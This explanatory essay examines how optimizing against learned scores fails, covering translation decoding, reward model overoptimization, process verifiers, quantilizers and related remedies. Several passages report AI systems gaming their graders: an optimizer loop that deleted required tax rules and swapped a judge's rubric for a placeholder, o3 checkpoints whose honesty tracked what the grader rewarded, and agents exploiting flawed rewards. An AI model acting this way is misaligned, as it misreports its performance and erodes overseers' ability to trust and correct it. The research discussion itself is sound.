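A long horizon lets errors build up and also gives the agent more plans to choose from. An agent that maximizes only its next reward has just one sensible plan, whatever its model predicts. As it looks further ahead, the best plan comes to depend on those predictions, and the optimizer's curse gets worse. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible formula fits the noise in its data.

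Later work supports the general idea, but Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that how well a lower discount factor works depends strongly on the data, including its amount and distribution. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, got good results in simulated robot tasks by using the learned model only for short predictions from situations the agent had been in. This limits the build-up of errors while still letting the agent take distant rewards into account.

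A learned model can support a great deal of search if it is accurate enough. DeepMind's MuZero searches using a model of the game that it has learned, instead of the game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) reports that MuZero kept getting stronger at Go with more search. On Atari video games the gains were much smaller and levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate.

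A shorter search can also give better results for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko (2008) studied pathfinding, where deeper lookahead sometimes gives worse routes. In Luštrek's experiments on maps from commercial computer games, this happened partly because a program looking *d* steps ahead searched only once every *d* steps, so programs with shorter lookahead searched more often.

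### The most probable translation

Researchers have compared complete search with beam search, the usual shortcut in machine translation. A neural translation model writes a translation one word at a time, giving a probability to each possible next word and to stopping. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words and of stopping after the last one. Beam search keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step, so it can miss the most probable complete translation if that one begins with an unlikely word.

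Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly for the most probable translation. Adding a word can never make a translation more probable, so the program can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one it has found. They tested this on the standard WMT15 English–German test set using BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation out of 100. Beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3, although it missed the most probable translation for 58% of the sentences. Exact search always found the most probable translation but scored only 2.1, and for 52% of the sentences that translation was empty.

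Much of this happens because a translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks as the translation gets longer. If each word in a 25-word translation has a probability of 80%, the whole translation has a probability of only about 0.4%. An empty translation requires only the choice to stop immediately, so it ranks first if that choice has a probability of 0.5%. Beam search worked partly because it usually dropped the empty translation.

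In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue that the evidence counts more against the rule of picking the most probable translation than against the model. Suppose a model gives a 5% probability to an empty output and divides the other 95% equally among a hundred good translations that differ only slightly. Each good translation has a probability of 0.95%, so the rule picks the empty output, even though a random sample from the model would be a good translation 95% of the time. They found that random samples from translation models matched the training data well in respects such as length, while the results of beam search did not.

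They recommend an approximate form of minimum Bayes risk decoding. The program draws translations at random, measures how similar each one is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. In the example, an empty output resembles only the few other empty ones, so its average similarity is low and the program doesn't return it. This method applies the expected-utility rule to translation, with the samples representing what the correct translation might be and similarity serving as the scoring function.

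*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) used a learned measure of similarity and found that human judges preferred the resulting translations to those from beam search, even though the model gave the beam search translations higher probabilities. But the new score is still a proxy. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) found that the method can favour short translations and common words, because some similarity measures do.

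The problem persisted in larger language models. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search on versions of LLaMA-7B, a general language model released that year, and still found degenerate outputs ranked as most probable. They point out that this can happen even if a model matches its training data perfectly. If a small share of the training examples have blank answers, a blank may be the most common single answer. LLaMA-7B is small by current standards, but today's chatbots avoid the problem mainly by sampling their answers instead of searching for the most probable one.

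Wider search does less harm in tasks with few acceptable answers. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, which has fewer acceptable answers because most of the sentence stays the same. The most probable correction was usually reasonable, and wider search did not cause the decline seen in translation.

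### What separates help from harm

In Pearl's game, searching almost to the end gives nearly random moves, but searching all the way gives perfect ones. A complete search doesn't need estimates there because the rules determine who has won. In translation, searching all the way gave the worst results. No rule determines how good a finished translation is, so even exact search still relied on the model's probabilities.

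When a search has to stop early, its success depends largely on how the errors in its evaluations are distributed. Stockfish's errors have a limited effect because most chess positions resemble their neighbours, and a deeper search often reaches captures and checkmates that make clear who is ahead. KataGo's evaluations are wrong in the same way across a whole family of related positions, but ordinary opponents seldom steer the game into them. The robot's estimate was also too high in every corridor, so the error grew with the length of the plan. Long translations have a similar problem because every extra word lowers their probability, however good the word is.

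Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend testing a system with different amounts of search, which can reveal some of these problems before anyone relies on it. But KataGo would have passed such a test against ordinary opponents, and the result would have given its developers good reason to give it more search.

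## Language models searching against learned scores

Nobody can write a formula for how good a chatbot's answer is, so developers usually train a reward model to score answers. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they pick. Developers can then select for high scores with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

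To test whether stronger selection still finds better answers, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of selected answers, and paying people to judge them is expensive. The standard experiment instead uses a large reward model, the gold model, and treats its scores as the answers' true quality. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from pairs of answers that the gold model has labelled. The researchers then select the answers with the highest proxy scores and check their gold scores.

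### A model in place of the human judge

This design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better, so the proxies learned from more consistent labels than any group of people would give.

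As selection got stronger, the proxy scores of the chosen answers kept rising, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Karl Cobbe and coauthors had found the same effect in 2021, when selecting among too many answers with a learned verifier lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each method. Both use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so *d* grows very slowly, from 1.9 at n = 100 to 3.2 at n = 60,000. The average gain in gold score is

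best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α measures how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n formula peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the best n is 100, for example, the formula predicts that the gain falls to zero at about n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

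Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at the same proxy score, the results looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more selection could be applied before the answers got worse. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

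Random errors like those that cause the optimizer's curse would slow the rise in gold score but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may still give longer answers higher scores when the extra words no longer help.

The main weakness of the design is that it measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. In an earlier project that Gao and colleagues mention, people watching a simulated robot hand rewarded it for grasping a ball, and it learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp it. A gold model trained on those people's choices would probably score this highly too, and the experiment would count it as a success. The gold model and the proxies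 were also built in the same way, and if they share mistakes, the real decline is worse than the measured one.

### What more preference data buys

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a newer version of the experiment to test how much a larger set of comparisons helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n.

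This best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so it flattened quickly as M increased. For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm, which also flattens quickly, did almost as well at 99.0%, but the square-root curve fitted better for the two larger proxies.

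Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model:

1. The true values of the possible answers follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest.
3. So even someone who extracts everything the comparisons contain can do no better than pick the best of those 2M answers.
4. The best of a large number of draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly with that number. Here it is on average at most √(2 ln(1 + 2M)) standard deviations above the mean.

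With 600 comparisons, this ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations. With 300,000, it is 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. Doubling the original ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons. (These figures assume that every answer in the data is a possible answer to the new prompt. If only some are, the ceiling is lower.)

The second step is unrealistic, because a reward model that has learned to prefer one clear explanation will usually prefer others like it. The real data still fitted the predicted curve well, which is some evidence that the theoretical model captures something important. But the gold model again supplied all the labels, and nobody has tested the formula on human preferences.

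A developer can therefore improve judgment with more data, but each further improvement takes much more data than the last. The proxy is only partly responsible, because excellent answers are rare and even a perfect judge would gain little from doubling the number of candidates once there are thousands. The measured gains are also higher than a developer should expect in practice, because the researchers chose the best n after seeing the gold scores, while a developer without a gold score has to guess when to stop. According to the theory, the KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, and a search that goes further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

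Collecting more comparisons also can't correct a bias in the labellers, such as a preference for confident answers over accurate ones. At some point the money must be better spent on more careful labelling.

### Scoring each step

Best-of-n scores only finished answers. On a long mathematics problem this wastes computation, because the model completes many solutions that went wrong early. Many systems therefore use a process reward model, a learned verifier that scores partial solutions. The system keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at each step, as in beam search for translation.

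When a verifier scores partial solutions, its errors affect which solutions the system finishes as well as which one it picks. If the verifier underrates a good partial solution, the system drops it, and no later check can bring it back. If it overrates a hopeless one, the system uses its remaining compute on it.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how a verifier's errors build up. Suppose the system chooses among four possible next steps, only one of which can still lead to the right answer. On average, the verifier rates that step higher than the others by twice the standard deviation of its errors. If the errors are normal and independent, the system picks the good step 82% of the time, but a solution that needs ten such choices in a row succeeds only 14% of the time. With sixteen possible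 steps and still only one good one, the system picks correctly 59% of the time and makes ten correct choices in a row only about 0.6% of the time.

Generating more candidates also raises the chance that at least one is good, so a wider search can help or harm, depending on how often the model generates a good step. Keeping several partial solutions instead of one makes the search safer, because it then discards all the good ones only if several bad ones outrank every good one.

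Joo and Klabjan also propose a remedy, maximin search. A verifier tends to make similar errors on similar partial solutions, so if it overrates one, it probably overrates its near-copies too, and the search may keep nothing else. For each set of partial solutions it could keep, maximin search adds up their scores and subtracts a penalty for how similar they are. If the verifier's errors vary smoothly enough, the penalty equals the largest total error the set could have, so the method picks the set with the highest guaranteed total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

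| Model and number of candidates | Best-of-n | Step search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Ordinary step search did worse than best-of-n in three of the four rows, but only one loss was large. Maximin search did better than both in every row. Joo and Klabjan report that it improved on step search by a relative average of 17–35%, but much of that comes from two competition sets with only 30 problems each, where a couple of extra correct answers can nearly double the score. They also cite a 2025 study by Cinquin and colleagues, in which step search fell further behind best-of-n as the search got deeper and as the problems became less like the verifier's training data.

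Another remedy is to let the system undo steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a verifier that is always one step late. Its score for a partial solution shows whether the previous step was good, but not whether the latest one was. A system that only moves forward can't use this score to choose its next step, because every option gets the same score. The score reveals a mistake only after the system has committed to it. If the system could erase steps, it could use the late score to go back and correct the mistake.

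Their algorithm, VGB, treats the partial solutions as a tree and wanders around in it at random. From any point, it may add a step or erase the latest one:

1. The chance of adding a particular step is proportional to the model's probability for that step multiplied by the verifier's score for the result.
2. The chance of erasing the latest step is proportional to the verifier's score for the current partial solution.
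3. Half the time the algorithm stays where it is, which the proof needs for technical reasons.

If the verifier gives a partial solution twice the score it deserves, the algorithm is more likely to enter it but also more likely to backtrack from it, and over a long run the two effects cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if finished answers can be checked exactly, and the verifier's other scores are never wrong by more than a fixed factor, the algorithm produces finished answers with almost exactly the right probabilities, however long they are. Without backtracking, small errors can add up. If a verifier overrates one of two equally good letters by 10% at every position, a thousand-letter text will contain about 524 copies of that letter instead of 500.

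This reliability requires a number of moves that grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, although a small change to the algorithm reduces that to the square. In tests that included balancing brackets and writing short Python test cases, VGB generally matched the intended range of answers more closely than forward-only sampling, but it usually needed more computation. The tasks were small, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the long solutions where errors matter most.

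### Automated judges and wrong labels

Some companies now have one language model rewrite another's instructions and a third judge whether the results have improved. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running such loops, mostly on contracts and legal compliance.

In one case, a program that turned human reviewers' comments into labels had a bug. If a certain phrase was missing from a record, the program labelled the contract clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. It labelled one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked tax clauses required by law. The model under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimizer traced the supposed error to the tax rules in the model's instructions and deleted them. This increased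 agreement with the labels but made the model worse at reviewing contracts.

A person checking contracts against the same faulty labels would have recorded one wrong result. The loop turned that result into a change that would affect every later contract with the same problem.

The loops also found weaknesses without being directed to them. One judge favoured explanations that contained certain standard terms, so the optimizer told the model to begin every explanation with a paragraph full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding problems. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and recorded 3 out of 5 for everything without reporting an error. Since most human scores were near the middle, the average error fell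 from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the placeholder.

Wahi tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its scoring guide. Over four rounds, exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the guide, raised agreement to 51.9%. The test had only 54 items, and a model had produced 39 of the reference scores, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Wahi's report is one engineer's account of systems that used small test sets, and it doesn't establish how often such failures happen. But the deleted tax rules are a clear example of how a wrong label can lead an optimizer to a harmful result even if every component works correctly afterward.

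### Proofs that a program can check

Search is much safer when an exact check replaces the learned score. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a theorem once in 10,000 attempts. If a program can check proofs exactly, 50,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance that at least one passes, and any proof that passes is correct. Now suppose the only check is a learned verifier that accepts every correct proof but also one wrong proof in a thousand. It will accept about ten wrong proofs for every correct one, and more attempts will not improve that ratio.

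*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of search methods for language models, finds that tree search works best when a system can reliably check the final answer, for example by running tests on a computer program. In mathematics and programming, it often improves results by 10–40% over taking the most likely next word each time. It usually adds little in open-ended writing, and more search can lower accuracy when the reward model is poor.

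The clearest successes are in mathematics. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) reports major AI-driven results in every area of the subject. The result in the title concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that getting from one corner of such a shape to another never requires more steps along the edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so the limit is three steps, which is exactly how many it takes to reach the opposite corner.

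Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its longest route was only 5% over Hirsch's limit. Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that attention then moved to the weaker claim that some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions always limits the number of steps. Researchers disagreed about whether this was true. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof, along with an AI solution to the other big open problem in optimization, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The disproof is 57 pages long, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, confirmed it.

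A reward model trained on expert opinions would have helped little here because the experts disagreed. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, regardless of how plausible it looks or whether it resembles earlier proofs, so a search can't succeed by producing a proof that only looks convincing.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of 188 papers written by an unreleased OpenAI model, marks which results have Lean proofs and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Even when Lean has checked a result, people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about another of OpenAI's 2026 results, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain problems. If someone wrote the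 conjecture down incorrectly, Lean could confirm a proof of the wrong statement. This is the third premise of the exhaustive-search argument in a much easier form, because mathematicians can usually state a conjecture in a few lines and agree on what it means, which nobody can do for "a good life for an ageing father".

Search alone also doesn't explain these results. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch disproof took or how much people guided the model. A program that tried every possible 57-page text in order would never have reached the disproof, so the model must have been very good at choosing what to try.

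### Training as a search over behaviour

Reinforcement learning is also a kind of search, although it works without listing every option. The model tries different behaviours, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A model that does what its developers intended can score as well as one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell the two models apart by watching what they do.

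In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They wrote two sets of fictional news articles, textbooks and research papers, and trained a copy of the same model on each. One set implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set implied the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

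The grader gap is the difference between the copies. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. Using two opposing authorities matters because a model that reads only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it, and write list comprehensions to please them.

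Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small and fairly flat. So the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just better at acting on whatever they had read.

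A similar change appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost. The late version's honesty depended heavily on that belief. An ordinary honesty test of the late version might therefore mainly show what the model thought the test rewarded.

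Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its scoring. That version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The team also trained three versions of that model to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each had its largest gap in favour of the authority it had learned to please.

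The main result comes from one training run, and the models were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The run wasn't compared with one that used a better or worse grader, so it can't show whether flaws in the grading caused the trend. A perfect grader might produce the same trend, since a model could still learn to seek the grader's approval and then behave differently when nobody is grading. The experiments didn't test how the models behave without grading.

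A large gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid being retrained so that it can pursue some other goal later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, but models with these different motives could act very differently once they had enough influence to no longer need the grader's approval.

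## Ways to limit the search or the trust placed in its scores

Designers who can't write a correct score can still change how a machine uses the one it has. They can shrink noisy estimates toward an average or, as Armstrong advises, sample only a limited number of possible worlds. Most other proposals either keep the machine from seeking out the top-ranked action or give it a reason to treat the ranking as unreliable.

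### Taking the first option that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often take the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which he called satisficing. As Simon (1978) explained in a Nobel lecture, they judge what is good enough by forming an aspiration about how good an option they should find. This aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. In theory, people could instead calculate when further searching is no longer likely to be worthwhile, but that calculation can be harder than the original decision.

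Simon suggested stopping early to save calculation, which doesn't matter to a machine with unlimited computing power. But stopping early can also protect a machine from errors in its score. In Gans's example of three answers, the best scores 0.62, while the worst, which is rare, scores 0.64. If a machine draws answers until one scores at least 0.6, it returns the best answer 96% of the time, and the true value averages 0.88, compared with at most 0.84 for best-of-n. But if the threshold is 0.63, only the worst answer passes, and the result is as bad as exhaustive search.

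A threshold also sets no upper limit, so it doesn't rule out extreme options. Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates this with a machine whose task is to paint one car pink, and whose score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The machine can never be certain that it has succeeded, so if it maximizes its expected score, it will keep using resources to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 and beyond. If it instead accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, it may paint one car and stop, but turning everything within reach into pink cars would also qualify. Which plan it chooses depends on which it evaluates first.

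A satisficing machine, which accepts any plan that meets a set target, might build another machine that maximises. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes a machine whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure it has made ten. Building a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible would also meet the target, and the rule does not exclude it. People who satisfice usually avoid such plans because ordinary options occur to them first.

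### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, designed a rule that specifies which options are ordinary. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a way to make satisficing precise. The designer chooses a trusted distribution of actions, D, such as the probability that a careful person would take each action, and a fraction *q*. The machine, called a quantilizer, then does the following:

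1. It ranks the actions by their scores.
2. It goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a total probability of *q* under D.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, with probability D(a)/q for each action *a*. (If the last action only partly fits into the fraction *q*, only the part that fits counts.)

When *q* is 1, the machine imitates the careful person. As *q* approaches 0, the machine gets closer to picking the top-scoring action that the person might ever take.

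Let c(a) be the harm from action *a* that the score leaves out, and assume it is never negative. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks *a*. The third step ensures that Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every action. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, so this cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting as the person would.

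Suppose a machine trades shares and its score is its profit. One in a million of the trades that a careful human trader might make would cause a crash that costs the public £10 billion, so the human's expected cost is £10,000 per trade. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks at random from the most profitable 1% of those trades. It causes a crash at most once in 10,000 trades, so its expected cost is at most £1 million per trade. It reaches that limit only if all the crash-causing trades are in that 1%. A machine that maximized profit might cause a crash with every trade.

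The designer doesn't have to know which trades are dangerous, and more computing power doesn't weaken the guarantee. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Best-of-*n* returns one of *n* ordinary draws, so it has a similar guarantee that its expected harm is at most *n* times that of a single draw. But it is less efficient. With Gans's answers, best-of-4 and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 both return the third answer 8% of the time, but the quantilizer's average true value is 0.86, compared with 0.84 for best-of-4, because the quantilizer never returns the second answer.

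MIRI adds that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task over to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under D. This protection would be weaker if D came from engineers whose job is to build powerful optimizers.

### What the quantilizer's guarantee leaves out

How well a quantilizer works depends heavily on the choice of D. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% of a person's possible actions score on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, about as high as the best of a hundred attempts. That may be enough for trading shares. But if a person would think of a certain cancer treatment only once in a billion attempts, finding it would require a *q* of around one in a billion, and the guarantee would then limit expected harm only to a billion times the ordinary level. Giving equal probability to every possible message would be worse, since nearly all of them are gibberish.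 A very accurate prediction of one person can also be a poor choice. If it gives 99.9% probability to a single action, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will take that action at least 90% of the time, so it will hardly improve on the person.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires three steps in a row, and a careful person would take each one once in a hundred times. The person would cause the disaster once in a million attempts, but a machine that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01 could take all three every time. If it instead quantilizes over whole plans, the probability of disaster is at most one in 10,000. But it then selects from the top 1% once per plan instead of once per step, so it gains much less.

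Rare catastrophes are a problem even for a single decision, because the guaranteed limit is a multiple of the ordinary cost, which the designer may not know. If one human trade in a million causes a crash, a record of 10,000 trades has a 99% chance of containing no crashes. A designer who relied on that record would think the ordinary cost was zero.

Hidden benefits can also mask hidden harm. Suppose 99% of a person's actions do one unit of good that the score ignores, while the other 1% do 99 units of harm. These average to zero, so the person seems harmless, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might choose only from the harmful 1%. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizing still has a guarantee if the hidden benefits have a known upper limit. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

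Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training each on the highest-scoring examples of human play. In the first task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. A program trained to maximize that score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and kept scoring. In the third task, a car had to reach a finish line, but its score measured how far to the right it was, and the maximizer stayed on a hillside.

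The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in all three tasks, but they clearly improved on plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and only at *q* = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. A shortage of data may explain part of the disappointing pinball result, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded games is about four games.

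### Penalties for departing from a reference model

Developers of language models more often penalize KL divergence from a reference model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best behaviour gives each output a probability proportional to

D(a) × e^(U(a)/β)

Here D is the reference model's distribution and U is the score. High-scoring outputs become more likely, but their original probabilities still count.

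If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. As with quantilizers, the expected hidden cost is therefore at most e^(1/β) times its original level. A β of about 0.22 gives a factor of 100, the same as *q* = 0.01. Halving β squares the factor to 10,000, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets lighter. If scores have no upper limit, this guarantee does not hold, and heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty nearly useless.

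The table applies several rules to Gans's three answers.

| Rule | Chance of returning the third answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 2% | 0.74 |
| First answer scoring at least 0.60 | 4% | 0.88 |
| First answer scoring at least 0.63 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 8% | 0.86 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 5% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

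How well each method works depends on its setting. To choose it, a designer needs some idea of how far up the ranking the score can be trusted.

The machine also has to keep its choices random. Carey points out that many methods add a bonus to the score for imitating people, and that choosing the action with the highest total doesn't guarantee any limit on hidden harm. If a person would take that action once in a million times, the machine takes it a million times as often, and any hidden harm from it grows by the same factor. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, a person has zero probability of taking any exact action, so the factor has no limit.

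### Groups of scorers and pessimistic scores

Another approach is to have several models score each option and take the average. This helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of J scorers has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two scorers' errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the standard formula for the variance of the average error:

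σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

As J grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero, but the second approaches ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred scorers are only about as good as two independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real models, four scorers were about as good as one and a half independent ones.

Searching through more options can cancel the benefit of averaging several scorers. If the errors in the average scores have variance *v* and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the option with the highest average score among K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, apart from any error that is the same for every candidate. If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging an unlimited number of scorers only halves *v* compared with using one. The limit on overrating for a million candidates is then the same as for a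 thousand candidates and a single scorer.

Disagreement among the scorers can signal when to distrust them, but it reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose five scorers all overrate long answers by one point. Their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better, so no calculation on the scores alone can tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answers. Another learned model may not be enough, because its own errors look just like errors that all the scorers share.

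A more cautious machine can use several scorers and rank each option by its lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the scorers disagree. An option's lowest score can't exceed its true value if at least one scorer doesn't overrate it. But both methods pass over good options that are merely unfamiliar, and they don't help when every scorer makes the same mistake.

Afrin and Shihab tested ways of combining scores from five scorers to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging the scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems. Taking the lowest score and penalizing disagreement each picked one for 13, a difference too small to mean much. The best single scorer got nine. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 44, so the scorers failed on most of the problems for which the search had found one. Groups of five did better than single scorers on average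 and overrated their choices less. The test used one small model that rarely answered correctly, so the gain might be very different for a stronger one.

### Treating the score as evidence

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, in which a machine treats the score it receives as evidence about what its designers want. The machine assumes that they chose a score that would lead to good results in the situations they had in mind. It then applies Bayes' rule to possible true goals V:

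P(V | U) ∝ P(U | V) × P(V)

P(V) is the prior probability of each goal V, and P(U | V) is high if maximizing U in those situations would have given good results by the standard of V.

Suppose the town that divides twelve million pounds among schools, roads and clean water wrote its scoring function when a private company still paid for the water. The budget had no effect on water then, so its absence from the score isn't evidence that water is worthless. When the company leaves, the machine should still treat it as possible that water matters as much as schools do. If it assigns this a 50% probability and maximizes expected true value, it spends £4.8 million each on schools and roads and £2.4 million on water. The true value is 4.01, close to the best possible 4.16.

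The result depends on the prior. If the machine assigns only a 1% probability to water mattering, it spends about £60,000 on water and the true value falls to 0.76. If it never considers water, it spends nothing on it. A more cautious machine could protect whatever has the least support under any plausible goal, but it too can protect only the things it considers.

The machine may also become certain while still being wrong. Suppose it watches the town's officials to learn how much they care about water, and assumes they spend money on what they value. In fact they care about water but neglect it because voters notice new roads more than new pipes. If, under the machine's assumption, each budget is twice as likely if the officials don't care about water as if they do, twenty budgets multiply the odds that they don't care by about a million. By then the machine has little reason to ask the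 officials anything, and more computing power would make its calculations more exact without correcting the assumption.

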